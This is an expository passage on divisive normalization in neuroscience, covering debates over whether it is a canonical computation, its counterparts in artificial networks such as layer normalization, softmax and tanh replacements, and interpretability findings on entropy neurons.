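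Lian and Burkitt found no simple formula for the penalty in networks of many neurons, so they designed one that rises steeply at high rates and trained the network on natural images. The network learned receptive fields like those of simple cells, and its responses levelled off as contrast rose. When they removed the penalty after training, an example neuron's response became proportional to contrast. The penalty depends on each neuron's own response, whereas saturation in V1 depends on contrast.

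*Sensory noise predicts divisive reshaping of receptive fields* gives a different reason to divide, based on the fact that noise in sensory signals grows with the signals. The best way to interpret such signals involves dividing each input before the neuron adds them up, whereas Heeger's model divides the total. Dividing the inputs separately changes the shape of the receptive field from one stimulus to the next, and experimenters could look for this change.

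Carandini and Heeger list several other benefits. Division can make the pattern of activity across a population independent of contrast, or of an odour's concentration, so that later areas can recognize the same orientation or odour at any strength. It can also simplify decoding. Suppose three neurons in MT prefer speeds of 0, 10 and 20 degrees per second and fire at 2, 5 and 3 spikes per second. Multiplying each rate by the neuron's preferred speed and adding the results gives 110. If higher contrast doubles all three rates, the sum doubles to 220 although the speed hasn't changed. Dividing each rate by the total first gives 11 degrees per second in both cases.

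These benefits require responses to depend on the ratios between inputs. Dividing by the largest input would achieve the same invariance as dividing by the sum. The semi-saturation constant, which every fitted version of the equation includes, reduces the invariance for weak stimuli.

Linked variances, Pareto inputs and noisy inputs are the only starting points here that lead to a particular form of division, and the three forms differ. In one, each neuron has its own pool; in another, all neurons share a pool; and in the third, the division happens at an earlier step. Each theory can explain why some neurons perform division, but none explains why the standard equation in particular should appear in so many places.

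### Computation or circuit

Carandini and Heeger concluded that normalization recurs because it is useful, though the importance of each benefit varies between systems. They wrote that the explanation "has to do with computation, not mechanism". They rejected the idea that normalization is widespread because a single circuit is, since experiments had already pointed to several different mechanisms.

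Kenneth Miller and his colleagues have looked for a shared circuit, at least within the cortex. In a 2015 paper, Rubin, Van Hooser and Miller described the stabilized supralinear network as a unifying circuit motif in sensory cortex. All cortical areas contain excitatory and inhibitory neurons that connect densely with their neighbours. If these connections are strong enough, and firing rises as a power of input, an area could show something close to normalization even if division brought it no benefit.

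A shared cortical circuit can't explain normalization in the fly's antennal lobe or light adaptation in the retina. Within the cortex, though, this account predicts, as a purely computational one does not, that areas should share the circuit's departures from the normalization equation, such as a surround that raises the response to a faint stimulus. If areas normalize with unrelated circuits, their departures should differ. Experimenters have mostly tested for these departures in V1. The circuit may also need more precise wiring than cortical areas have in common. Lian and Burkitt describe its connections as fine-tuned, and Obeid and Miller needed particular patterns of connections to reproduce surround suppression.

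Philosophers have debated what kind of explanation normalization offers. In 2011 David Kaplan proposed that a model in computational neuroscience explains something only to the extent that its variables correspond to parts of a mechanism, and its equations to causal relations between those parts. Mazviita Chirimuuta argued in 2014 that canonical computations are a counterexample. No single mechanism can explain why normalization is widespread, because different systems use different mechanisms. In her view, these systems share a need to encode information efficiently.

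An explanation of this kind starts from what a brain area has to encode. Theorists work out which operation would encode it best, then check whether the area's neurons do something similar. Chirimuuta argues that this is a real explanation because it shows what would change if conditions were different, which many mechanists also accept as the test of an explanation. *Natural Image Statistics and Divisive Normalization* (Wainwright, Schwartz and Simoncelli, 2001), her example, extended the argument from linked variances to adaptation. The model's constants change with the statistics of what the animal has recently seen, and a theorist can predict that change without knowing the circuit.

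Wajnerman Paz (2017), in *Pluralistic Mechanism*, replies that the benefits of normalization are at least as varied as its circuits. The benefits Carandini and Heeger list include sensitivity in the retina, invariance in the antennal lobe and decoding in MT. If varied circuits rule out a single mechanistic explanation of why normalization is widespread, then varied benefits also rule out a single explanation from coding efficiency. He argues that both kinds of explanation are available for normalization in one brain area. The efficiency explanation also depends on the mechanistic one, because it has to show that the neurons carry out the operation, not just that the operation would be useful.

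Others dispute that varied circuits call for a new kind of explanation. *Neural Computation, Multiple Realizability, and the Prospects for Mechanistic Explanation* argues that canonical computations do not show that modelling the mechanisms has little explanatory value. Brun and colleagues, in *How do Computational Models in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences Explain?*, take a middle position. They compare several accounts of computational explanation, including Chirimuuta's, and conclude that many, but not all, can meet the same standards as causal explanations.

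Wajnerman Paz's objection is the most damaging, though Chirimuuta could answer that all these systems need to represent inputs that vary over a huge range, such as light, odours and perhaps rewards, with a limited range of firing rates. But this need is too general to explain division, because almost any curve that levels off would meet it, including one with no normalization pool. The theories that do lead to division need more specific conditions, such as linked variances or Pareto-distributed inputs, and nobody has shown that these hold in parietal cortex or MSTd. Bucher and Brandenburger also point out that conveying the most information is a less suitable goal for an animal choosing between rewards than for a sensory system.

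### How much a recurring ratio shows

A sceptic could say that normalization recurs because its equation can describe almost any neuron. Neurons have maximum firing rates, so the response to two strong stimuli together will often be smaller than the sum of the responses to each alone. A modeller can match almost any shortfall by adjusting the equation's constants.

A contrast curve alone does little to answer the sceptic. The example neuron fires at 20, 50, 80 and 94 spikes per second for gratings of 10, 20, 40 and 80% contrast. A different formula,

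$$R=100\left(1-e^{-(c/27)^{1.2}}\right)$$

gives 26, 50, 80 and 97. It contains no pool and no division by other neurons' activity, but in a noisy recording it would be hard to tell from the normalization equation.

Of the two formulas, only the normalization equation predicts that a mask that doesn't excite a neuron can still suppress it. The sceptic's reading fails where experiments have confirmed predictions that require a pool, as in the fruit fly's antennal lobe and in MSTd. That reading is harder to dismiss for the many areas where researchers tested no rival form of suppression.

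The claim that normalization is canonical is testable only if some result could count against it. Carandini and Heeger allow both the circuit and the benefit to vary, so the main thing left to test is the form of the equation. If modellers give the numerator and denominator separate exponents, or switch the surround on and off depending on the image, the equation can fit more results and is harder to test. Finding one area that doesn't normalize would not refute the claim, because a canonical computation need not appear everywhere, and Carandini and Heeger don't say how many areas must use it.

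Researchers could test whether normalization is a canonical computation by choosing a set of brain areas before seeing any data, fitting the constants using single stimuli, and using them to predict responses to combinations. Normalization would lose its special status if its predictions failed in most of these areas, or if another formula with as many constants predicted the responses equally well. The case would also weaken if recordings of each area's inputs showed that a few early stages perform the division and later areas inherit the result.

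A failure of efficient coding as an explanation of why neurons normalize would be less serious, because they might still normalize for another reason. Bucher and Brandenburger suggest testing the explanation by changing the distribution of stimuli in an experiment and checking whether the exponent and pool weights change to match.

Normalization is only loosely a mechanistic motif, meaning an arrangement of parts that works the same way wherever it recurs. Understanding such a motif in one place lets researchers predict what will disrupt it in another, but normalization doesn't allow this. For example, blocking GABA receptors reduces the suppression between odours in the fly but not the suppression caused by masks in cat V1. The stabilized supralinear network would be a better example of a mechanistic motif if experiments confirmed it in several cortical areas.

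Carandini and Heeger suggest that some psychiatric and neurological disorders are failures of normalization itself, and not of a particular brain area. If each area divides by different means, it is not obvious why one fault would weaken the division in all of them. A common fault would be easier to explain if the areas shared a circuit, but Carandini and Heeger rejected a shared circuit as the explanation for why normalization recurs.

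## Normalization in artificial neural networks and the search for shared motifs

Researchers can record every unit in an artificial neural network, delete any operation and rerun the same inputs, which nobody can do with a brain. Most large networks divide activity by a pooled total somewhere, but engineers wrote that division into the code, so its presence is not evidence that learning or evolution tends to arrive at it. Networks that keep working after someone removes the division are more informative, as are networks that behave as if they divide although nobody designed them to.

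An artificial neural network passes numbers through layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and often applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a measure of error called the loss. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each token (a word or part of one) has its own list of numbers, one per channel, and every layer updates the list.

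### Divisions that engineers build in

AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, contained a close relative of the normalization equation. Its designers, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, called it local response normalization and compared it to inhibition between real neurons. It divided each filter's output $a_i$ by a sum over five neighbouring filters at the same place in the image:

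$$b_i=\frac{a_i}{\left(2+10^{-4}\sum_j a_j^2\right)^{0.75}}$$

The 2 in the denominator acts like a semi-saturation constant, because the denominator barely changes until the sum of squares reaches the thousands. For large inputs, the denominator grows as the input to the power 1.5 while the numerator grows linearly, so the output of a filter active on its own peaks at an input of 200 and then falls.

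Later designs dropped this layer in favour of a family that shares one formula, which Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) set out in *Transformers without Normalization*:

$$y_i=g_i\,\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sqrt{s^2+\varepsilon}}+b_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the activity of channel $i$, $\mu$ and $s^2$ are the mean and variance of the pool, and training sets the gain $g_i$ and the offset $b_i$. The small constant $\varepsilon$ takes the place of $\sigma^2$ in the normalization equation. (Machine-learning papers write $\sigma$ for the standard deviation, which is a different quantity from the semi-saturation constant.)

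Batch normalization, introduced in 2015, compares a channel's activity with the same channel's activity for the other images in the batch, so its pool contains no other channels. After training, engineers normally freeze the mean and variance. The layer then becomes a fixed linear rescaling, so it can't produce suppression by a mask.

Layer normalization, from 2016, pools over all the channels of a single token and so resembles an untuned pool. Root-mean-square normalization, common in recent language models, leaves out the mean. With a gain of 1 and no offset, the square of its output is

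$$y_i^2=\frac{x_i^2}{\varepsilon+\frac{1}{N}\sum_k x_k^2}$$

This is the normalization equation with an exponent of 2, $\gamma$ equal to the number of channels $N$, and $\sigma^2=N\varepsilon$.

Softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, is also a division by a pool:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

A transformer uses softmax to set how much each token draws on the others (attention), and again at the end to turn scores for possible next tokens into probabilities. The driving input is $e^{x}$, and there is no constant in the denominator.

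The effect of the constant shows up when all the inputs double. For the normalization equation, the example below uses $\gamma=1$, $n=2$ and $\sigma=10$.

| Operation | Pool | Outputs for 2, 4, 6 | Outputs for 4, 8, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization equation | Many neurons | 0.03, 0.10, 0.23 | 0.05, 0.20, 0.44 |
| Local response normalization | Neighbouring filters | 1.2, 2.4, 3.6 | 2.4, 4.7, 7.1 |
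| Layer normalization | All channels of a token | −1.2, 0, 1.2 | −1.2, 0, 1.2 |
| Root-mean-square normalization | All channels of a token | 0.5, 0.9, 1.4 | 0.5, 0.9, 1.4 |
| Softmax | All scores in the list | 0.02, 0.12, 0.87 | 0.00, 0.02, 0.98 |

Layer and root-mean-square normalization discard the overall strength of the input, because $\varepsilon$ is there only to prevent division by zero. A V1 neuron that normalized this way would respond as strongly to a grating at 1% contrast as to one at 100%. Softmax retains an effect of overall strength, since scaling up all the inputs gives the largest one a greater share of the output.

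Two papers brought these layers closer to the neural model. In 2016 Mengye Ren and colleagues treated batch, layer and divisive normalization as members of one family and found that a larger constant in the denominator, corresponding to $\sigma$ in the neural model, often helped. In 2022 Michelle Miller, SueYeon Chung and Kenneth Miller added divisive normalization between filters to AlexNet, a network then ten years old, and learned the constants through training. Accuracy generally rose by a modest one or two percentage points, including in versions that already had batch normalization.

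### Transformers without the division

Zhu and colleagues plotted the outputs of trained layer-normalization layers against their inputs. The points for each token fall on a straight line because the layer divides all the token's channels by the same number. Tokens whose values are more spread out have larger divisors and therefore shallower lines, and together the lines form an S-shaped curve. About 99% of the points lie in the nearly straight middle of this curve, and the layer compresses the few extreme values.

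The team then replaced every such layer with an S-shaped curve that has no pool:

$$y_i=g_i\tanh(\alpha x_i)+b_i$$

The function tanh levels off at −1 and 1, and training sets one value of $\alpha$ for each layer. An image classifier scored 82.5% with tanh and 82.3% with layer normalization. Language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, trained on 200 billion tokens, reached a loss with tanh within 0.01 of their loss with root-mean-square normalization. Removing tanh from the image classifier while keeping $\alpha$ made training fail.

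Responses can level off without a normalization pool, as with contrast curves in V1. When tanh layers replace a transformer's normalization layers, a large value in one channel can't suppress another channel at that step, yet the network works as well as before. These networks apparently depend more on limiting extreme values than on competition between channels. Training also moved $\alpha$ close to the inverse of the typical spread of activity, so a fixed number replaced part of what the pool had computed for each token.

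Other curves work too. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, searched through many and chose one based on the error function. The same kind of image classifier scored 82.8% with it. The curve does not have to level off, since networks also trained successfully with several that grow slowly without limit, though they scored slightly lower.

One candidate has the form $x/\sqrt{\beta+x^2}$, a normalization equation whose pool contains only the unit itself. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derives a function of this type from layer normalization and shows that it treats extreme values more like layer normalization than tanh does. This closer resemblance brought no advantage in the tests by Chen and colleagues, where it scored 82.2%, a little below tanh, although the differences are tenths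 of a percentage point.

The tanh replacement sometimes worsens performance. In *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?*, Verma (2026) trained language models on far less text. With 64 million parameters, tanh lowered the loss on new text by 27% when the model was trained on 1 million tokens, but raised it by 19% with 118 million tokens. With 3.8 billion parameters, tanh no longer helped on the small dataset and raised the loss by 28% on the larger one. Verma concludes that the tanh curve limits how closely a network can fit its data, which helps when data are scarce.

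That trend is hard to reconcile with the equal performance that Zhu and colleagues found at 200 billion tokens. Tuning may explain some of the discrepancy, because Zhu and colleagues chose the starting value of $\alpha$ separately for each size of language model, and Verma found that raising $\alpha$ reduced the penalty.

### Removing it after training

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, started with trained GPT-2 models that already relied on the division, in four sizes from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. In each normalization layer, they replaced the standard deviation with its average, a fixed number, which makes the layer linear. Replacing it in every layer at once damaged a model beyond repair, so they converted one layer at a time and retrained briefly after each step. They also penalized differences between tokens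 in the size of the model's activity, so the model learned to keep it steady.

After 300 to 800 steps of retraining, the models without layer normalization gave the correct next token about 3% to 9% less probability than the best comparison model did on text filtered to resemble the retraining data. Further retraining did not close the gap. On the unfiltered text, a few passages raised the largest model's average loss from about 2.4 to 130.

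The experiment shows that a network can learn to manage without the division in layer normalization, much as an animal's recovery from a brain lesion shows that other tissue can take over. This is a narrower claim than Baroni and colleagues' conclusion that layer normalization can't play a substantial role in language modelling. The damage from removing the division all at once shows how much the original models depended on it.

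Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, gradually removed the normalization inside small transformers during training. The loss rose by only 0.7% to 1.5%. The last normalization layer, just before the output, had a separate function.

Softmax converts scores of 2 and 0 into probabilities of 88% and 12%. Doubling the scores to 4 and 0 raises the first probability to 98%. A network that already gives the right token the highest score can therefore lower its loss by making all its scores larger, and without the last normalization layer the scores grew rapidly. With the layer in place, doubling the final activity doesn't change the scores, so the network can't lower its loss by scaling up that activity. Kanavalau and colleagues could remove this layer too if they added a penalty that held the size of the activity near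 a fixed target. So the last layer mainly fixes a scale, which doesn't require competition between channels.

Layer normalization also affects learning. Training sends error signals backwards through the network, and a layer's shared divisor rescales those signals and mixes them across channels. *Inhibitory normalization of error signals improves learning in neural circuits* (2026) describes networks with separate excitatory and inhibitory units, in which inhibition normalized the excitatory activity. These networks performed worse than networks with built-in layer normalization, but matched them when the error signals were normalized too. The neural equation describes responses, not this effect on learning, so cortex and a transformer could both use division but benefit from it differently.

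All of these transformers still use division, because softmax divides across tokens in attention and across possible next tokens at the output. The experiments show that the pool across channels is unnecessary, at least for these tasks.

### Division in networks that remember

Division looks more useful in recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves and can hold information over time. Gu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory*, built one around the division. Leaving out noise, its equations are

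$$\tau_R\frac{dR}{dt}=-R+\frac{Jf(R)+I}{\eta+G},\qquad \tau_G\frac{dG}{dt}=-G+Wf(R)$$

$R$ is the activity of the main units, $I$ the outside input, $G$ the pool's signal and $\eta$ the semi-saturation constant. The matrices $J$ and $W$ hold the connection weights, and $f$ is a simple response curve. Training determines everything except $f$.

The networks had to remember a direction through a delay, or track an angle from a changing velocity signal. An ideal memory for angle has a continuous ring of states and can stay equally well at any point on it. Standard recurrent networks with learned gates (GRUs and LSTMs) tend to break the ring into separate resting points, so the remembered angle drifts to the nearest one. About 90% of the networks with division formed a proper ring, compared with fewer than half of the gated ones. The gated networks failed to learn the delay task.

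The most useful comparison was between a network that used division and one that used subtraction instead. When the networks had to hold a direction through a delay, their rings were almost the same. When the velocity signal kept changing, the subtractive network's ring broke up into resting points, while the divisive network's stayed smooth.

Gu and colleagues call division mathematically essential for the smooth ring, but the subtractive networks also did well on the task, so the task itself doesn't require division. Over very long delays, the smooth ring did worse than the subtractive networks because noise makes its memory drift, while their resting points correct such errors.

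The divisive networks also had much simpler connections. With 256 main units, their weights effectively used 35 to 38 dimensions, while those of the gated networks used over 240. Gu and colleagues attribute this to division, which damps the training signal for very active units. But the subtractive networks' weights also used fairly few dimensions, so much of the difference probably comes from other features that the divisive and subtractive networks share.

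Similar ring-like memories appeared in ORGaNICs, circuits whose responses settle to the values given by the normalization equation. In *Unconditional stability of a recurrent neural circuit implementing divisive normalization* (2024), Gu and colleagues report that these circuits learned through standard training and performed about as well as LSTM networks.

### Division that nobody wrote in

If normalization is a good solution to a common problem, networks should sometimes learn it without having it built in. In *Divisive normalization underlying efficient inference in a deep generative model*, Martos et al. (2025) looked for it in a variational autoencoder trained on natural images as a model of V1. The encoder in this type of network describes an image with a set of hidden variables and an uncertainty for each, and the decoder produces an approximation of the image from them.

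The standard version showed limited evidence of normalization. After the team added one hidden variable, $s$, that multiplies the decoder's whole output, the trained encoder showed several signs of divisive normalization. Its responses also became less variable as normalization grew stronger, as in V1.

In the main test, reported in *Remedying Uncertainty Representations in Visual Inference Through Explaining-Away Variational Autoencoders*, Catoni, Martos and colleagues (2024) plotted the value of each hidden variable against the output of its linear filter alone for each image, and measured the slope. The slope became shallower as contrast rose in the network with the scaling variable, but not in the standard network. Division by a contrast-dependent pool would produce this shallower slope.

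Suppose a hidden variable has a value of 3 and the decoder multiplies it by a scale $s$ of 10. The filter returns 30, and the encoder can recover the 3 only by estimating the scale from the rest of the image and dividing by it. Training did find this division without anyone building it into the encoder, but the division undoes a multiplication that the designers built into the decoder.

The standard network's failure may be the more interesting result. It was trained on the same images, with the linked variances from which Schwartz and Simoncelli derived normalization, and it had the same number of hidden variables. It reconstructed the images well without learning to divide, so natural images and a pressure to encode them compactly were evidently not enough to produce normalization.

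*Brain-like Variational Inference* (2024) derives the rules of a spiking network from an objective similar to the autoencoder's. These rules include a multiplicative form of normalization, so the network had normalization before it was trained. After training on still images, its units responded sooner at high contrast, as V1 neurons do.

*Beyond Divisive Normalization* describes a network trained to combine signals from two senses in the statistically optimal way. Its units only add up their inputs and pass the result on, without any division. The network still showed the known principles of multisensory integration, which researchers had taken as support for explicit normalization, and it behaved much like neurons in a parietal area. It also did not need the regular pattern of connections that a built-in normalization pool requires. The paper concludes that the brain need not use explicit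 division to combine signals from different senses.

Whether this network "normalizes" depends on the definition. Its wiring has no normalization pool, but it might still qualify under Carandini and Heeger's. Researchers could test this by fitting the normalization equation to the network's responses to single cues and checking whether it predicts the responses to pairs.

### Neurons that use the division as a mask would

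Networks can also learn to use normalization that is already built into their architecture. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo and colleagues (2024) studied "entropy neurons", units in a language model's last layer that have large output weights but hardly change which token the model predicts. Their output points in directions that have almost no direct effect on the scores computed in the final step. However, it increases the total activity, and layer normalization divides by that total.

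Suppose the activity has a length of 10 and would give three tokens scores of 4, 2 and 0. An entropy neuron adds 10 units at right angles to this activity, in a direction that has no direct effect on the scores. The total length becomes 14.1, so normalization scales the original activity by a factor of 0.71, and the scores fall to 2.8, 1.4 and 0. The top token's probability drops from 87% to 77%, but the order of the tokens stays the same.

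An orthogonal mask has the same effect in the normalization equation. No engineer designed this use of layer normalization. Because it lowers confidence, it helps when the model is wrong and hurts when it is right, as expected. Stolfo and colleagues also traced a case in which attention heads that detect repeated text act through entropy neurons to control the model's confidence as it continues the repetition.

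Baroni and colleagues tested the mechanism by removing the division. They identified the same three entropy neurons in a medium-sized GPT-2 with and without layer normalization, then replaced each neuron's activity with its average. This raised the loss in the original model but had no effect in the one without normalization. The model without normalization was also overconfident, and its predictions had an average entropy (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are) of 2.53, compared with 2.86 in the original. The entropy neurons' loss of influence probably explains only part of this overconfidence, because the rest of the network had to adapt too.

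The researchers replaced one operation, confirmed that the neurons were still present, and found that their effect disappeared. Few experiments on brains isolate an operation this precisely, because a drug or a pulse of light changes many things at once. The remaining weakness is that the researchers retrained the altered model, so it is no longer quite the network they set out to explain.

### Shared features and shared circuits

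Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain trained networks by breaking them down into features (the properties of the input that they represent) and circuits (the weighted connections between features). In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues proposed the universality hypothesis, which holds that different networks learn the same features and circuits. They had found units that detect curves in several image networks, but they presented the hypothesis as speculative. If it is right, researchers can apply what they learn from one network to others instead of starting again with every important model.

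Later evidence is mixed. In 2023, Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda trained small networks on a type of algebra problem. Every network used a method from the same family, but the particular version varied with the random starting weights. The same year, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that small changes in design could lead networks to learn quite different algorithms for modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. In 2024, Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 models that differed in their random starting weights and found that only 1% to 5% of neurons had close counterparts in the other models. Those few included neurons that adjust the model's confidence.

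Zhong's networks gave the same answers by different mechanisms, which is close to what Carandini and Heeger describe in brains. Normalization therefore supports a weaker claim than universality. In interpretability work, it may be sensible to look for a division in a new network, but a researcher who finds one still has to work out how that network does it. For example, a tool that judged a model's confidence from its entropy neurons would fail on the models of Baroni and colleagues, where those neurons are present but no longer work.

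Some researchers draw stronger lessons from neuroscience. Catoni and colleagues argue that machine learning should make more use of the link between scaling variables and normalization. As evidence, they show that their modified autoencoder gave higher uncertainty estimates for blurred X-rays and unfamiliar images, both of which a standard autoencoder handled badly. Gu and colleagues see division as a building block for networks that track continuous quantities. Both groups tested modest networks on fairly simple problems.

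The tanh transformers are the obvious objection, because removing division by a pool should have hurt performance more if artificial networks generally needed it. But average performance may be a poor measure of what division does. In Burg and colleagues' model of macaque V1, division added little accuracy but accounted for most of the cross-orientation suppression. Removing layer normalization from GPT-2 likewise changed the average loss little but noticeably changed the model's confidence.

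The large number of artificial networks that use normalization is almost no evidence that it is a canonical computation. Language models have layer or root-mean-square normalization because their designers copied it from earlier transformers, much as related species inherit a trait from a common ancestor. Even the early examples are not fully independent of the biological evidence, because neuroscience influenced AlexNet. Normalization in flies and monkeys is better evidence because nobody designed their circuits, although they too share a distant ancestor.

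A network trained from scratch with tanh layers would be a fairer test. Researchers could hold one unit's driving input fixed, raise the activity of other units in the same layer, and check whether later responses fall by a ratio or by a fixed amount. They would need to hold the attention weights constant, because softmax already divides. If they found divisive suppression between channels, training would have restored an operation that the network's designers removed. That would be much closer to an independent discovery than anything in a standard transformer.
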